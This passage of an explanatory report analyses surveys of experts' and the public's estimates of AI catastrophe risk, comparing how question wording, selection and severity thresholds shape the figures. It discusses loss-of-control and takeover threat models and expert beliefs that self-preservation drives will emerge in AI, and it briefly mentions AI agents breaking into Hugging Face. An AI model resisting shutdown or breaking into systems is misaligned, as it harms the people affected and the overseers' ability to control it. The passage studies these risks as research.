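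Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares all measured opinion shortly after people had read or heard the material, and none reports a follow-up weeks later. The Harvard audience's average confidence in their estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people who raised their estimates also tended to gain confidence. Firmly held opinions might last longer, but a follow-up would have to confirm that.

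YouGov's figures dipped between 2023 and late 2024, which may be a sign that alarm can fade. But Hou and colleagues point out that an effect too small to detect after one sitting could build up over repeated exposure. People who see a frightening headline every week might never return to their original level of concern.

### Which messages make people want to act

Campaigners need people to act, because concern alone puts no pressure on a government. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 American adults which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

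The method was maximum difference scaling. Each respondent saw four randomly drawn messages at a time and picked the most and the least compelling. They did this 15 times, so they saw each message about three times. A message gets a positive score if people picked it as most compelling more often than as least compelling, and a score of about zero if they picked it equally often as each.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. In their abstract, Trippenbach and colleagues describe existential risk as the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

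With three messages per theme, one badly chosen message can lower a theme's average score. This happened with mental health, where one message described an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average rose to about zero. The low score for existential risk also depends on just three messages, and different ones might have done better. The themes also differed in ways other than how catastrophic they were. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so people do not reject every warning of mass death.

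Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaigning and policy organisations: the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They had already concluded from psychological research that warnings of extinction put people off, and they present the message test as confirmation. But they say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act themselves, and they want the public to mobilise over jobs and children partly because the resulting laws might also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

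The focus groups they draw on raise a difficulty for that plan, because a message can outperform 17 others and still not bring people to a protest. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the threat as political, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, motivated by the similar puzzle that many people expect AI to transform work, yet it has not become a strongly polarising political issue.

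### How headlines can raise concern without mobilising people

Hoes and Gilardi found that reading headlines about existential risk raises people's estimate of what AI could do. Trippenbach and colleagues tested campaign messages and found that existential risk was the theme least likely to make people act. These findings can both be right, because the first study measured beliefs about AI and the second measured how well messages moved people to act.

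A person could become more worried about an AI catastrophe after reading headlines and still prefer to sign a petition about jobs. Suppose a bus driver rates AI's capability to cause a catastrophe at two out of five, then raises the rating to three after reading five alarming headlines. Hoes and Gilardi would record this as a large effect. The driver then sees four campaign messages and chooses the one about jobs, because driverless buses are already on trial in the next town. Trippenbach and colleagues would record a win for jobs and perhaps a loss for existential risk.

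The two studies also differ in what they compared the messages with. Hoes and Gilardi compared people who had read the headlines with people who had read nothing, so they could detect a change. Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages only with each other, so their ranking doesn't show whether any of the 18 were effective. People who already worried about their jobs may have picked messages about jobs because they agreed with them, in which case the messages confirmed a concern without adding to it.

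A campaign might persuade many more people of the danger and still gain few activists, since most voters in The Argument's poll who expected extinction left AI out of their top two issues.

An experiment could show each person one message or none, then record both how worried they are and whether they sign a petition. Hoes and Gilardi measured support for a petition on responsible AI development and whether people signed it, but their article is mainly about the ratings.

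People may support AI regulation even if they don't worry about catastrophe. In Engagious's first round of focus groups, both worried and unworried participants favoured all six proposed safety measures, including a requirement that companies have a "kill switch" for turning off AI in a crisis. Conservatives preferred such specific measures to "more regulation" in general, and some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them.

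## Surveys that ask experts for the probability of catastrophe

The best-known expert estimate of existential risk from AI is 5%, the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Medians from other groups of experts range from less than 1% to 25%. The groups did not all answer the same question, and they were recruited from very different sources.

### A survey of 2,778 researchers

In October 2023, AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published the year before in any of six leading AI conferences or journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people took part, 15% of those with working email addresses. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version under the same title in October 2025.

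About half of the respondents, chosen at random, estimated the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The question specified no time frame, and it covered misuse as well as loss of control.

A few high answers can pull a mean far above the median. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 35 and 80%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 16.2%, because the two highest answers contribute 115 of the 162 points in the total. Changing the 80% answer to 20% would lower the mean to 10.2% and leave the median at 5%.

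The median better shows what a typical researcher thinks. The mean is more useful to someone who trusts all the respondents equally and wants a single probability to act on, because it gives weight to the minority who think catastrophe is likely. Neither figure shows how much researchers disagree. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in early January 2024 were all variations on researchers seeing a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Such headlines make it sound as if researchers had agreed on a number.

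Worried researchers may have been more likely to take part. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by offering everyone $50 and describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5%. Only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest, so they can't have produced the result by themselves.

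Few people quit when they reached the questions about extinction, since 95% of those who started the survey finished it. But the completion rate doesn't measure the views of the 85% who never replied. Some known gaps in the sample suggest that the survey understates worry. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did respond gave higher estimates than others.

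### When the question mentions control

The other half of the respondents saw one of two variants. One asked about catastrophe caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the other added a 100-year limit to the general question. AI Impacts had also used the general question and the variant about control in 2022.

| Cause of extinction or severe disempowerment | 2022: answers | 2022: median | 2022: mean | 2023: answers | 2023: median | 2023: mean |
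|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future AI | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | – | – | – | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The control question produced higher estimates, even though a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI and so can't be more likely than the whole category. In 2023 the means differed by 3.2 points, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 gap ran in the same direction but, with so few answers, was small enough to be due to chance.

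The availability heuristic may be part of the reason, since naming a cause makes the event easier to picture. Some respondents may also have read the control question as "If people can't control AI, how likely is extinction?", which would get a higher answer. The wording allows either reading, so the 10% median is an uncertain estimate of the probability of catastrophe through loss of control. It is not an estimate of the probability of loss of control itself, which could happen without catastrophe.

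About 650 respondents also judged how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait for which the median answer was below an even chance. But 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, so many researchers evidently expect AI to surprise its operators without expecting it to seek power.

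### The same answer since 2016

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked survey respondents to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example, was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. The median was again 5% in 2023. The 2022 report also mentions a survey by Zhang and colleagues that found 2% with a similar question.

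Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Respondents also became slightly less inclined to expect extremely good outcomes, so they seem to have moved away from extreme predictions in general rather than become less worried. Answers to the direct questions about extinction showed no clear change.

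This stability is surprising. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT came out and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. Researchers' estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task also moved from 2060 to 2047. Apparently researchers did not think that an earlier arrival made catastrophe more likely. But many people round small probabilities to 5% or 10%, so opinion can shift a good deal before the median moves from one round number to the next.

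AI Impacts has since published results from its 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that forecast dates moved earlier again. As the 2023 survey showed, earlier dates don't necessarily come with higher estimates of extinction risk.

### Forecasters with a track record

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. The experts had responded to invitations and advertisements, and many already worked on existential risk. Participants made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams for months, with incentives to persuade one another.

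The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of individual forecasts ranged from about one in a million to 37%. The debates did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer together.

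The organisers later set up a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions in waves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of a wave that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The catastrophe in question was one that AI directly causes and that kills more than a tenth of the world's population (about 800 million people today) within five years.

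Experts gave separate estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10% applies only if progress is rapid, so quoting it alone would be misleading. *Introducing LEAP*, which describes an earlier wave, reports that the average expert put the chance of rapid progress by 2030 at 23% and the chance of slow progress at 28%, which leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk in the middle case is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk by 2100 is roughly 4% to 8%. This calculation is rough because it mixes medians with averages from different waves, and a commenter on the post argues that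 the organisers may well have misreported the answers about the scenarios.

The panel considered much smaller disasters far more likely. Experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, while superforecasters gave 70% and members of the public only 35%. The forecasters thought the most likely sources were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Since superforecasters thought serious harm from AI was likely, their low 2022 estimates of extinction may reflect doubt that even a serious accident would cause human extinction.

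### Specialists in AI risk

People who had chosen to work on these dangers gave much higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the lowest matched the median answer from AI researchers in 2023.

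The question did not limit the cause to AI, and attendees interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought would not necessarily be bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

The 25% figure is also not mainly about AI escaping control. Most attendees (73%) said the field should direct more effort to scenarios in which people use AI to seize power, and attendees leaned slightly towards spending less on takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals. Those answers concern where extra money would do the most good rather than which danger is more likely, but they suggest that misuse accounts for part of the 25%.

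A critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them essays promoting some of those ideas, and then polled them. An organiser replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the essays. This addresses the concern about the essays but not the one about who was invited.

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and can revise them after seeing what the group thinks. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, but repeated rounds can produce agreement that comes more from conformity than from evidence.

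MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study of 272 participants from 37 countries, conducted in three rounds in late 2025. The participants specialised in assessing AI risk and came from industry, universities, government and civil society. They rated 24 kinds of risk over a five-year horizon. If current trends continued, they judged 18 to be more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe. With reasonable and cost-effective countermeasures, the number fell to five.

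The Delphi study set a far lower bar for catastrophe than AI Impacts did, so its much more alarming results are not directly comparable with that survey's 5%. It counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm as a catastrophe. The LEAP experts saw a one-in-four chance that, if AI progressed rapidly, Americans would report at least $93 billion in cybercrime losses for 2031. Fraud could therefore come close to the Delphi study's threshold without anyone losing control of an AI system.

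The researchers warn against adding up the 18 risks because the categories overlap and one kind of disaster may set off another. For example, with a 10% chance for each risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, but 10% if they all described the same event.

### The estimates side by side

The table gives medians, with means in brackets where the surveys reported them.

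| Who answered | How they came to take part | When | Outcome | Horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Invited because of their publications; 15% response | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 5% (16.2%) |
| 661 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Same survey | October 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | None | 10% (19.4%) |
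| AI experts in the persuasion tournament | Responded to invitations and advertisements | 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Chosen for past accuracy | 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | Attended an invitation-only summit and agreed to publication | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% (34%) |
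| AI experts on the LEAP panel | Members of a standing panel | May–June 2026 | AI directly kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| 272 specialists in AI risk (Delphi study) | Took part as specialists from 37 countries | Late 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | Five years | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

### Why the numbers differ

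Some of the largest gaps between estimates come from differences in the severity of the disaster being asked about. The same LEAP experts gave a 62% probability to a disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and between 1% and 5% to one that kills a tenth of humanity by the same date. The Delphi results can't be compared directly with the others because "catastrophe" covers both a million deaths and 800 million.

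The time horizon changed estimates much more in one survey than in another. LEAP asked the same experts about three dates, and their estimates for rapid progress rose tenfold between 2030 and 2100. AI Impacts asked separate groups of researchers, and the mean was 14.4% with a limit of 100 years and 16.2% without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Researchers may think that nearly all the danger falls within the next century, or people may pay little attention to a deadline unless they see another one beside it.

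Selection probably matters most in the comparison between researchers and safety leaders. The AI Impacts question with the 100-year limit is the closest match for the leaders' question, since both covered extinction and disempowerment over a similar period. The median was 5% among researchers and 25% among safety leaders. The leaders could count causes other than AI, but that is unlikely to explain a fivefold gap. Even assuming rapid progress, LEAP's experts raised their estimate only from 10% to 15% when they could include catastrophes from any cause. The remaining explanations are that the surveys were more than two years apart and that people who think the danger is large are more likely to make a career of working on it.

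The tournament gives a cleaner example because experts and superforecasters answered the same question at the same time. The experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters' median. The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed had a median of about 50% before the talk, ten times the researchers' figure on a similar question.

Selection does not show which group is right. Safety specialists may have become worried by studying the problem closely, or they may have started studying it because they were already worried. Field found that the least concerned experts also knew the least about basic concepts in AI safety, which is consistent with both explanations. Researchers who build AI also have motives to believe that their work is safe.

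The format of a question can change the answers even when the event stays the same. In 2023, respondents who divided 100% among good and bad outcomes gave extremely bad outcomes a mean probability of 9%, well below the 16.2% from the direct question about extinction. The two outcomes are similar but not identical. The tournament's organisers found a much larger effect in an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite. College graduates' estimates of existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was put, and were far lower when people first saw examples of the odds of rare events.

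That experiment raises the possibility that "5%" often means "small, but I wouldn't rule it out". Someone with the same view who has just read the odds of being struck by lightning may write 0.001%. Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers' training with numbers might partly protect them from this effect, and point out that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher figures. But wording did affect the researchers' answers elsewhere in the survey. They gave a 50% chance of machines that can do every task by 2047, and of machines that can do every job by 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same. Some researchers also object that asking about extinction at all imposes a frame. AI Impacts can reply that it used several wordings and asked half the sample about everyday harms first.

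### Numbers from individuals

News reports often put survey results next to the p(doom) of well-known people. Axios lists Elon Musk at around 20%, Dario Amodei at 10% to 25%, Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20% and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, gave no percentage but called doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". These are public statements by people whom reporters chose to quote, so their average would not represent any population. It would also leave out experts who refuse to guess.

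Such figures also lose details when people repeat them. In September 2026 an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* in Tom's Hardware. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes the statement correctly but then restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030, shortening the period from ten years to about four.

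Shendruk mainly objects that a percentage makes a claim with no data behind it seem scientific. AI Impacts accepts that researchers' forecasts are unreliable but defends collecting them. It argues that governments have to act on some view of the future, and that for years many people assumed nobody working in AI was worried. A survey can disprove that assumption even if every estimate in it is wrong. This defence works better for a survey than for one person's p(doom), because a single figure shows only that one person is worried.

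Experts' past forecasts of AI progress are another reason to treat their risk estimates with caution. Kestin and Soares note that AI reached the level needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021. People who misjudged the speed of progress may also have misjudged the danger, but it is unclear from this error whether their estimates are too high or too low.

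### Whether estimates moved in 2026

No survey has asked the same kind of experts the same question about catastrophe both before and after the events of summer 2026. The safety leaders answered in February, and the LEAP wave closed on 10 June, a month before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The Delphi study and the AI Impacts surveys came before both.

Experts in both the tournament and LEAP estimated the probability that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, which allows a rough comparison over a longer period. The median AI expert in the tournament gave 12% in 2022. In 2026, the median LEAP expert gave 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These estimates don't show growing alarm, but the experts were different people, and the tournament had attracted many who were already concerned about existential risk.

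Some individuals did change their minds in public. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The statement is unusually relevant because it refers to loss of control and a short period. But Christiano has worked on this danger for years, so his view is little evidence of what the thousands of researchers who haven't done so think.

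The best sign of a wider shift comes from researchers' views on policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, about 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions differ, so the rise may be smaller than it looks. Researchers could also want a slower pace for reasons other than catastrophe, such as job losses.

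LEAP's forecasts give an idea of how much estimates might have risen if experts had come to expect faster progress. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one raises the estimate for 2100 by only 0.8 points (0.1 × (10 − 2)). An expert could therefore come to expect much faster progress and still report a p(doom) in single figures.

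## What AI researchers say worries them and how they differ from the public

When asked to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad, AI researchers typically say 5%. In another survey, which let researchers describe in their own words what worried them most about AI, only about 3% mentioned existential risk. The two survey teams disagree about which kind of question is worth asking. AI researchers and the public worry about many of the same harms but expect very different benefits.

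### An open question to researchers in 92 countries

The 3% comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), a paper by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL). They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers in four fields of AI on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. Their analysis covers 4,260 people in 92 countries. Of these respondents, a quarter were in the United States, 77% worked at universities or research organisations and 81% were men.

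The stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The 5,318 people who finished it were 5.3% of those invited, and the 4,260 in the analysis were 4.3%. The team offered no payment, so people with strong views about AI's effects on society may have been more willing to reply. O'Donovan and colleagues assume some such self-selection occurred.

One question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", received 3,718 written answers. Topic-modelling software gave unhelpful results, so the team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, giving each answer up to three. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the main coder, Karanam, acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories. O'Donovan and colleagues report no measure of how well coders agreed, and another team might have got somewhat different figures.

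| Category | What it covers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public | 10.6% |
| Misuse | Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | Fewer jobs, or AI in place of human workers | 7.1% |
| Hype | Exaggerated claims about AI | 5.1% |
| Bias | Unfair results from AI systems | 4.5% |
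| Alignment and control | Keeping AI in line with human values and under control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | Superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Human in the loop | Too little human oversight of decisions | 1.9% |
| Safety | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | Loss of human agency or meaning | 1.0% |

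The most common worries are about what people do with AI, though no single worry dominates. Some respondents explicitly contrasted these worries with loss of control. One wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", then described people and companies using much cruder systems for their own benefit.

The 3.4% for existential risk is still too narrow a measure of worry about losing control, because several other categories cover related fears. Existential risk (3.4%), alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) add up to 12.0%. This total is a maximum, because one answer could count in up to three categories. For example, an answer saying that a superintelligent system with the wrong values would wipe out humanity might be counted three times, under advanced AI, alignment and existential risk.

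The true share must be at least 4.0%, the size of the largest of the five categories. For comparison, malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, but slightly under 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them. A similar overlap would reduce the 12% to about 11%. The overlap is probably greater here, since existential risk and control are so closely connected.

Some answers in the five categories have little to do with control. For advanced AI, O'Donovan and colleagues quote a respondent who merely called artificial general intelligence (AGI) "the most interesting one". AGI usually means AI that can match or surpass people at most tasks. The 12% also leaves out the category for human oversight, which includes a respondent's fear that people would widely delegate important decisions to algorithms, an outcome close to passive loss of control.

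The ranking also depends on how finely the team divided the answers. Malicious use comes first partly because it is one broad category, while worries about control are split among several narrow ones. Merging only the worries about control would bias the ranking the other way, since malicious use and misuse could be merged too. However one groups the answers, more researchers put harmful or careless use of AI first than put loss of control first.

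Researchers' main worries varied with whether they thought AGI was inevitable. Among respondents, 51% agreed that it is and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. But those who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so expecting very powerful AI does not generally make researchers want to slow down.

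### How a risk can worry many people and come first for few

The UCL survey shows how much an open question about one worry can understate concern. Only 8.8% of answers to the open question mentioned misinformation. When respondents could select as many harms as they liked from a list, 77% selected misinformation and fake news, according to Tech Brew (2025).

Existential risk could follow the same pattern. Suppose that 60 of 100 researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% or more. Of those 60, 56 regard fake videos or lost jobs as almost certain and name one of those as their main worry. The other four are the only researchers who name extinction. A survey of probabilities would correctly report a median of at least 5%, and a survey of main worries would correctly report that 4% of researchers name extinction.

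This only partly reconciles the two surveys. A 5% chance that eight billion people will die amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and anyone who ranked their worries by expected deaths would put that far above fake videos. Since few researchers name extinction first, they may not rank their worries this way, or they may regard extinction as too remote to worry about now. They may also rarely think about the 5% figure unless asked for it. The UCL results fit all three explanations, and the last would support critics who think the figure misrepresents researchers' concerns.

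### The dispute over asking for probabilities

Those critics include O'Donovan and colleagues, who object that AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the source of the 5%, treated AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. An engineer who trains software to find tumours in scans is an expert on that software, but not necessarily on whether humanity will survive the century.

O'Donovan and colleagues also argue that a question about probability reveals little about how varied or uncertain researchers' views are, and doesn't let researchers express other ways of thinking about risk. For example, a researcher who thinks the real danger is the power of a few companies can only answer the extinction question with a low number, and so looks unworried. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. They prefer to ask scientists about their own field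 and let the scientists decide what counts as a problem.

Katja Grace, who has led the AI Impacts surveys, defends their method in AI Impacts' FAQ and considers it stronger than UCL's. Her team tested the questions on people who thought aloud as they answered. It also looked up details about many people who had not replied to check how they differed from respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues describe no such check.

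Grace compares AI Impacts' response rate of 15% with 4% for UCL. This exaggerates the difference, because the 15% includes everyone who answered anything, while the 4% includes only the people in UCL's final analysis. The rates are 15% and 7.6% if both include everyone who started, or 14% and 5.3% if both include only those who reached the end. AI Impacts' rate is still two to three times UCL's, probably in part because it paid respondents. Grace also criticises UCL for leaving out 20% of completed surveys and for not making clear how it chose whom to invite. The 2026 paper describes the search for authors in detail, which answers the second criticism.

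Grace also responds to the suspicion that people who answer "5%" often mean a far smaller chance. Someone whose true estimate was one in a million, and who felt obliged to give a whole number, would write 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and those answers would be hard to interpret if people who wrote 5% meant less than 1%. This is a good argument against the idea that respondents merely rounded up, but a weaker one against the possibility that they had no settled estimate and chose a number that sounded cautious.

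The two sides nearly agree on one point. Grace says AI researchers often seem to express more concern about other issues than about extinction, and it is unclear what kind of disaster they have in mind when they answer. The UCL answers support the first observation much better than the anecdotes she had to rely on.

O'Donovan and colleagues go further and conclude that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain about it than people at a distance, an idea they call "distance lends enchantment". Their results do not test this well. The researchers named a wide variety of worries, but each researcher could be sure about a different danger. The idea also concerns people one step away from the research, such as investors and executives, whom the team did not survey.

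Researchers who don't name loss of control when asked an open question about their worries may think it is impossible, or may give it a 20% chance but worry more about war. Asking for a probability would separate these two groups, but it wouldn't show whether someone who answers "20%" ever thinks about the subject. A survey could ask the same people both questions, with the open one first so that the mention of extinction doesn't influence what they name. Neither team has published such a comparison.

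### Tool or agent: why experts disagree

Field studied 111 experts to learn why some take loss of control seriously and others dismiss it, which the previous two surveys were not designed to explain. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety. Most of the people Field invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that Field also took part in.

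Field chose which beliefs to ask about by analysing 42 earlier interviews with AI experts and turning the most common objections into nine statements. The answers to five of the statements formed two clusters.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| **AI as a controllable tool** | |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
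| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| **AI as an uncontrollable agent** | |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

Experts who agreed with one statement in a cluster tended to agree with the others. For example, those who saw AI as a tool also tended to want AGI sooner. But the two clusters overlap. Since 43% thought the risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements.

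Many respondents did not know about instrumental convergence, the main theoretical argument for expecting self-preserving behaviour. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" the idea, which understates experts' familiarity with it.

Among the experts, 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge, but at most 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence, the theory that predicts them. So at least 14% expected these drives without knowing the argument, perhaps because of films, experience with AI systems, or an analogy with animals.

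Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people can always turn AI off. The correlation was −0.30, so familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in that belief (0.30²). For the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5%. Most of the disagreement must therefore have other sources.

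Even these weak links may be partly due to the few safety researchers in the sample, who know the theory because it is part of their job. Safety researchers' average agreement that people can always turn AI off was 1.29 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.93 among academics. The 1.29 probably comes from only seven people, since all nine of the group's published averages match whole numbers divided by seven.

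Field also had respondents read a short text. Some read the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why AI might be hard to control, others read one of two other warnings, and a comparison group read an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for scepticism, a good explanation should have reduced it, although a few minutes of reading is a weak test and only 87 people reached this part of the survey.

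Experts can also be unworried because they think AI powerful enough to escape control is a long way off. In Field's sample, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to lead to AGI. AI has advanced quickly since these experts answered, which gives them more cause to reconsider than those who are unworried because they think AI can be switched off.

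### Worries that researchers and the public share

O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers questions that Britain's Office for National Statistics had put to the UK public in 2023. Choosing from the same list of harms, both groups had the same top three: misinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Their rankings differed from fourth place on, where the public put worse customer service and researchers put less social contact. The team had expected researchers to see AI very differently from the public.

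The comparison is rough because the researchers lived all over the world and answered about a year later. However, the team found no substantial differences between its British respondents and the rest, so nationality probably doesn't explain the match.

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions for the Pew Research Center report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed the public in August 2024 and the experts between August and October. The experts had published or spoken at one or more of 21 conferences, ranging from NeurIPS to business events such as the AI and Big Data Expo. There are no official figures on who works in AI, so the researchers could not weight the experts' answers to match the profession.

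| | US public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Extremely or very concerned about** | | |
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job loss | 56% | 25% |
| **Expect a positive effect over 20 years on** | | |
| The United States | 17% | 56% |
| The economy | 21% | 69% |
| Medical care | 44% | 84% |
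| Elections | 9% | 11% |
| **Think it extremely or very likely within 20 years that** | | |
| AI will cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |

Misinformation and bias worried AI experts and the public about equally, and hardly anyone in either group expected AI to be good for elections. About 60% of the public and 56% of experts were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Most people in both groups had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively or that companies would develop it responsibly. Among experts, 60% of those at universities lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those in private business.

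Job loss is the main exception. More than twice as many members of the public as experts were highly concerned about it, and 64% of the public but only 39% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. But experts were as likely as the public to expect fewer cashiers (73% in both groups) and almost twice as likely to expect fewer truck drivers (62% and 33%). A third of experts thought AI would make little difference to the total number of jobs and 19% expected it to create more than it destroys, so many must expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones.

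### Benefits that researchers expect and the public doubts

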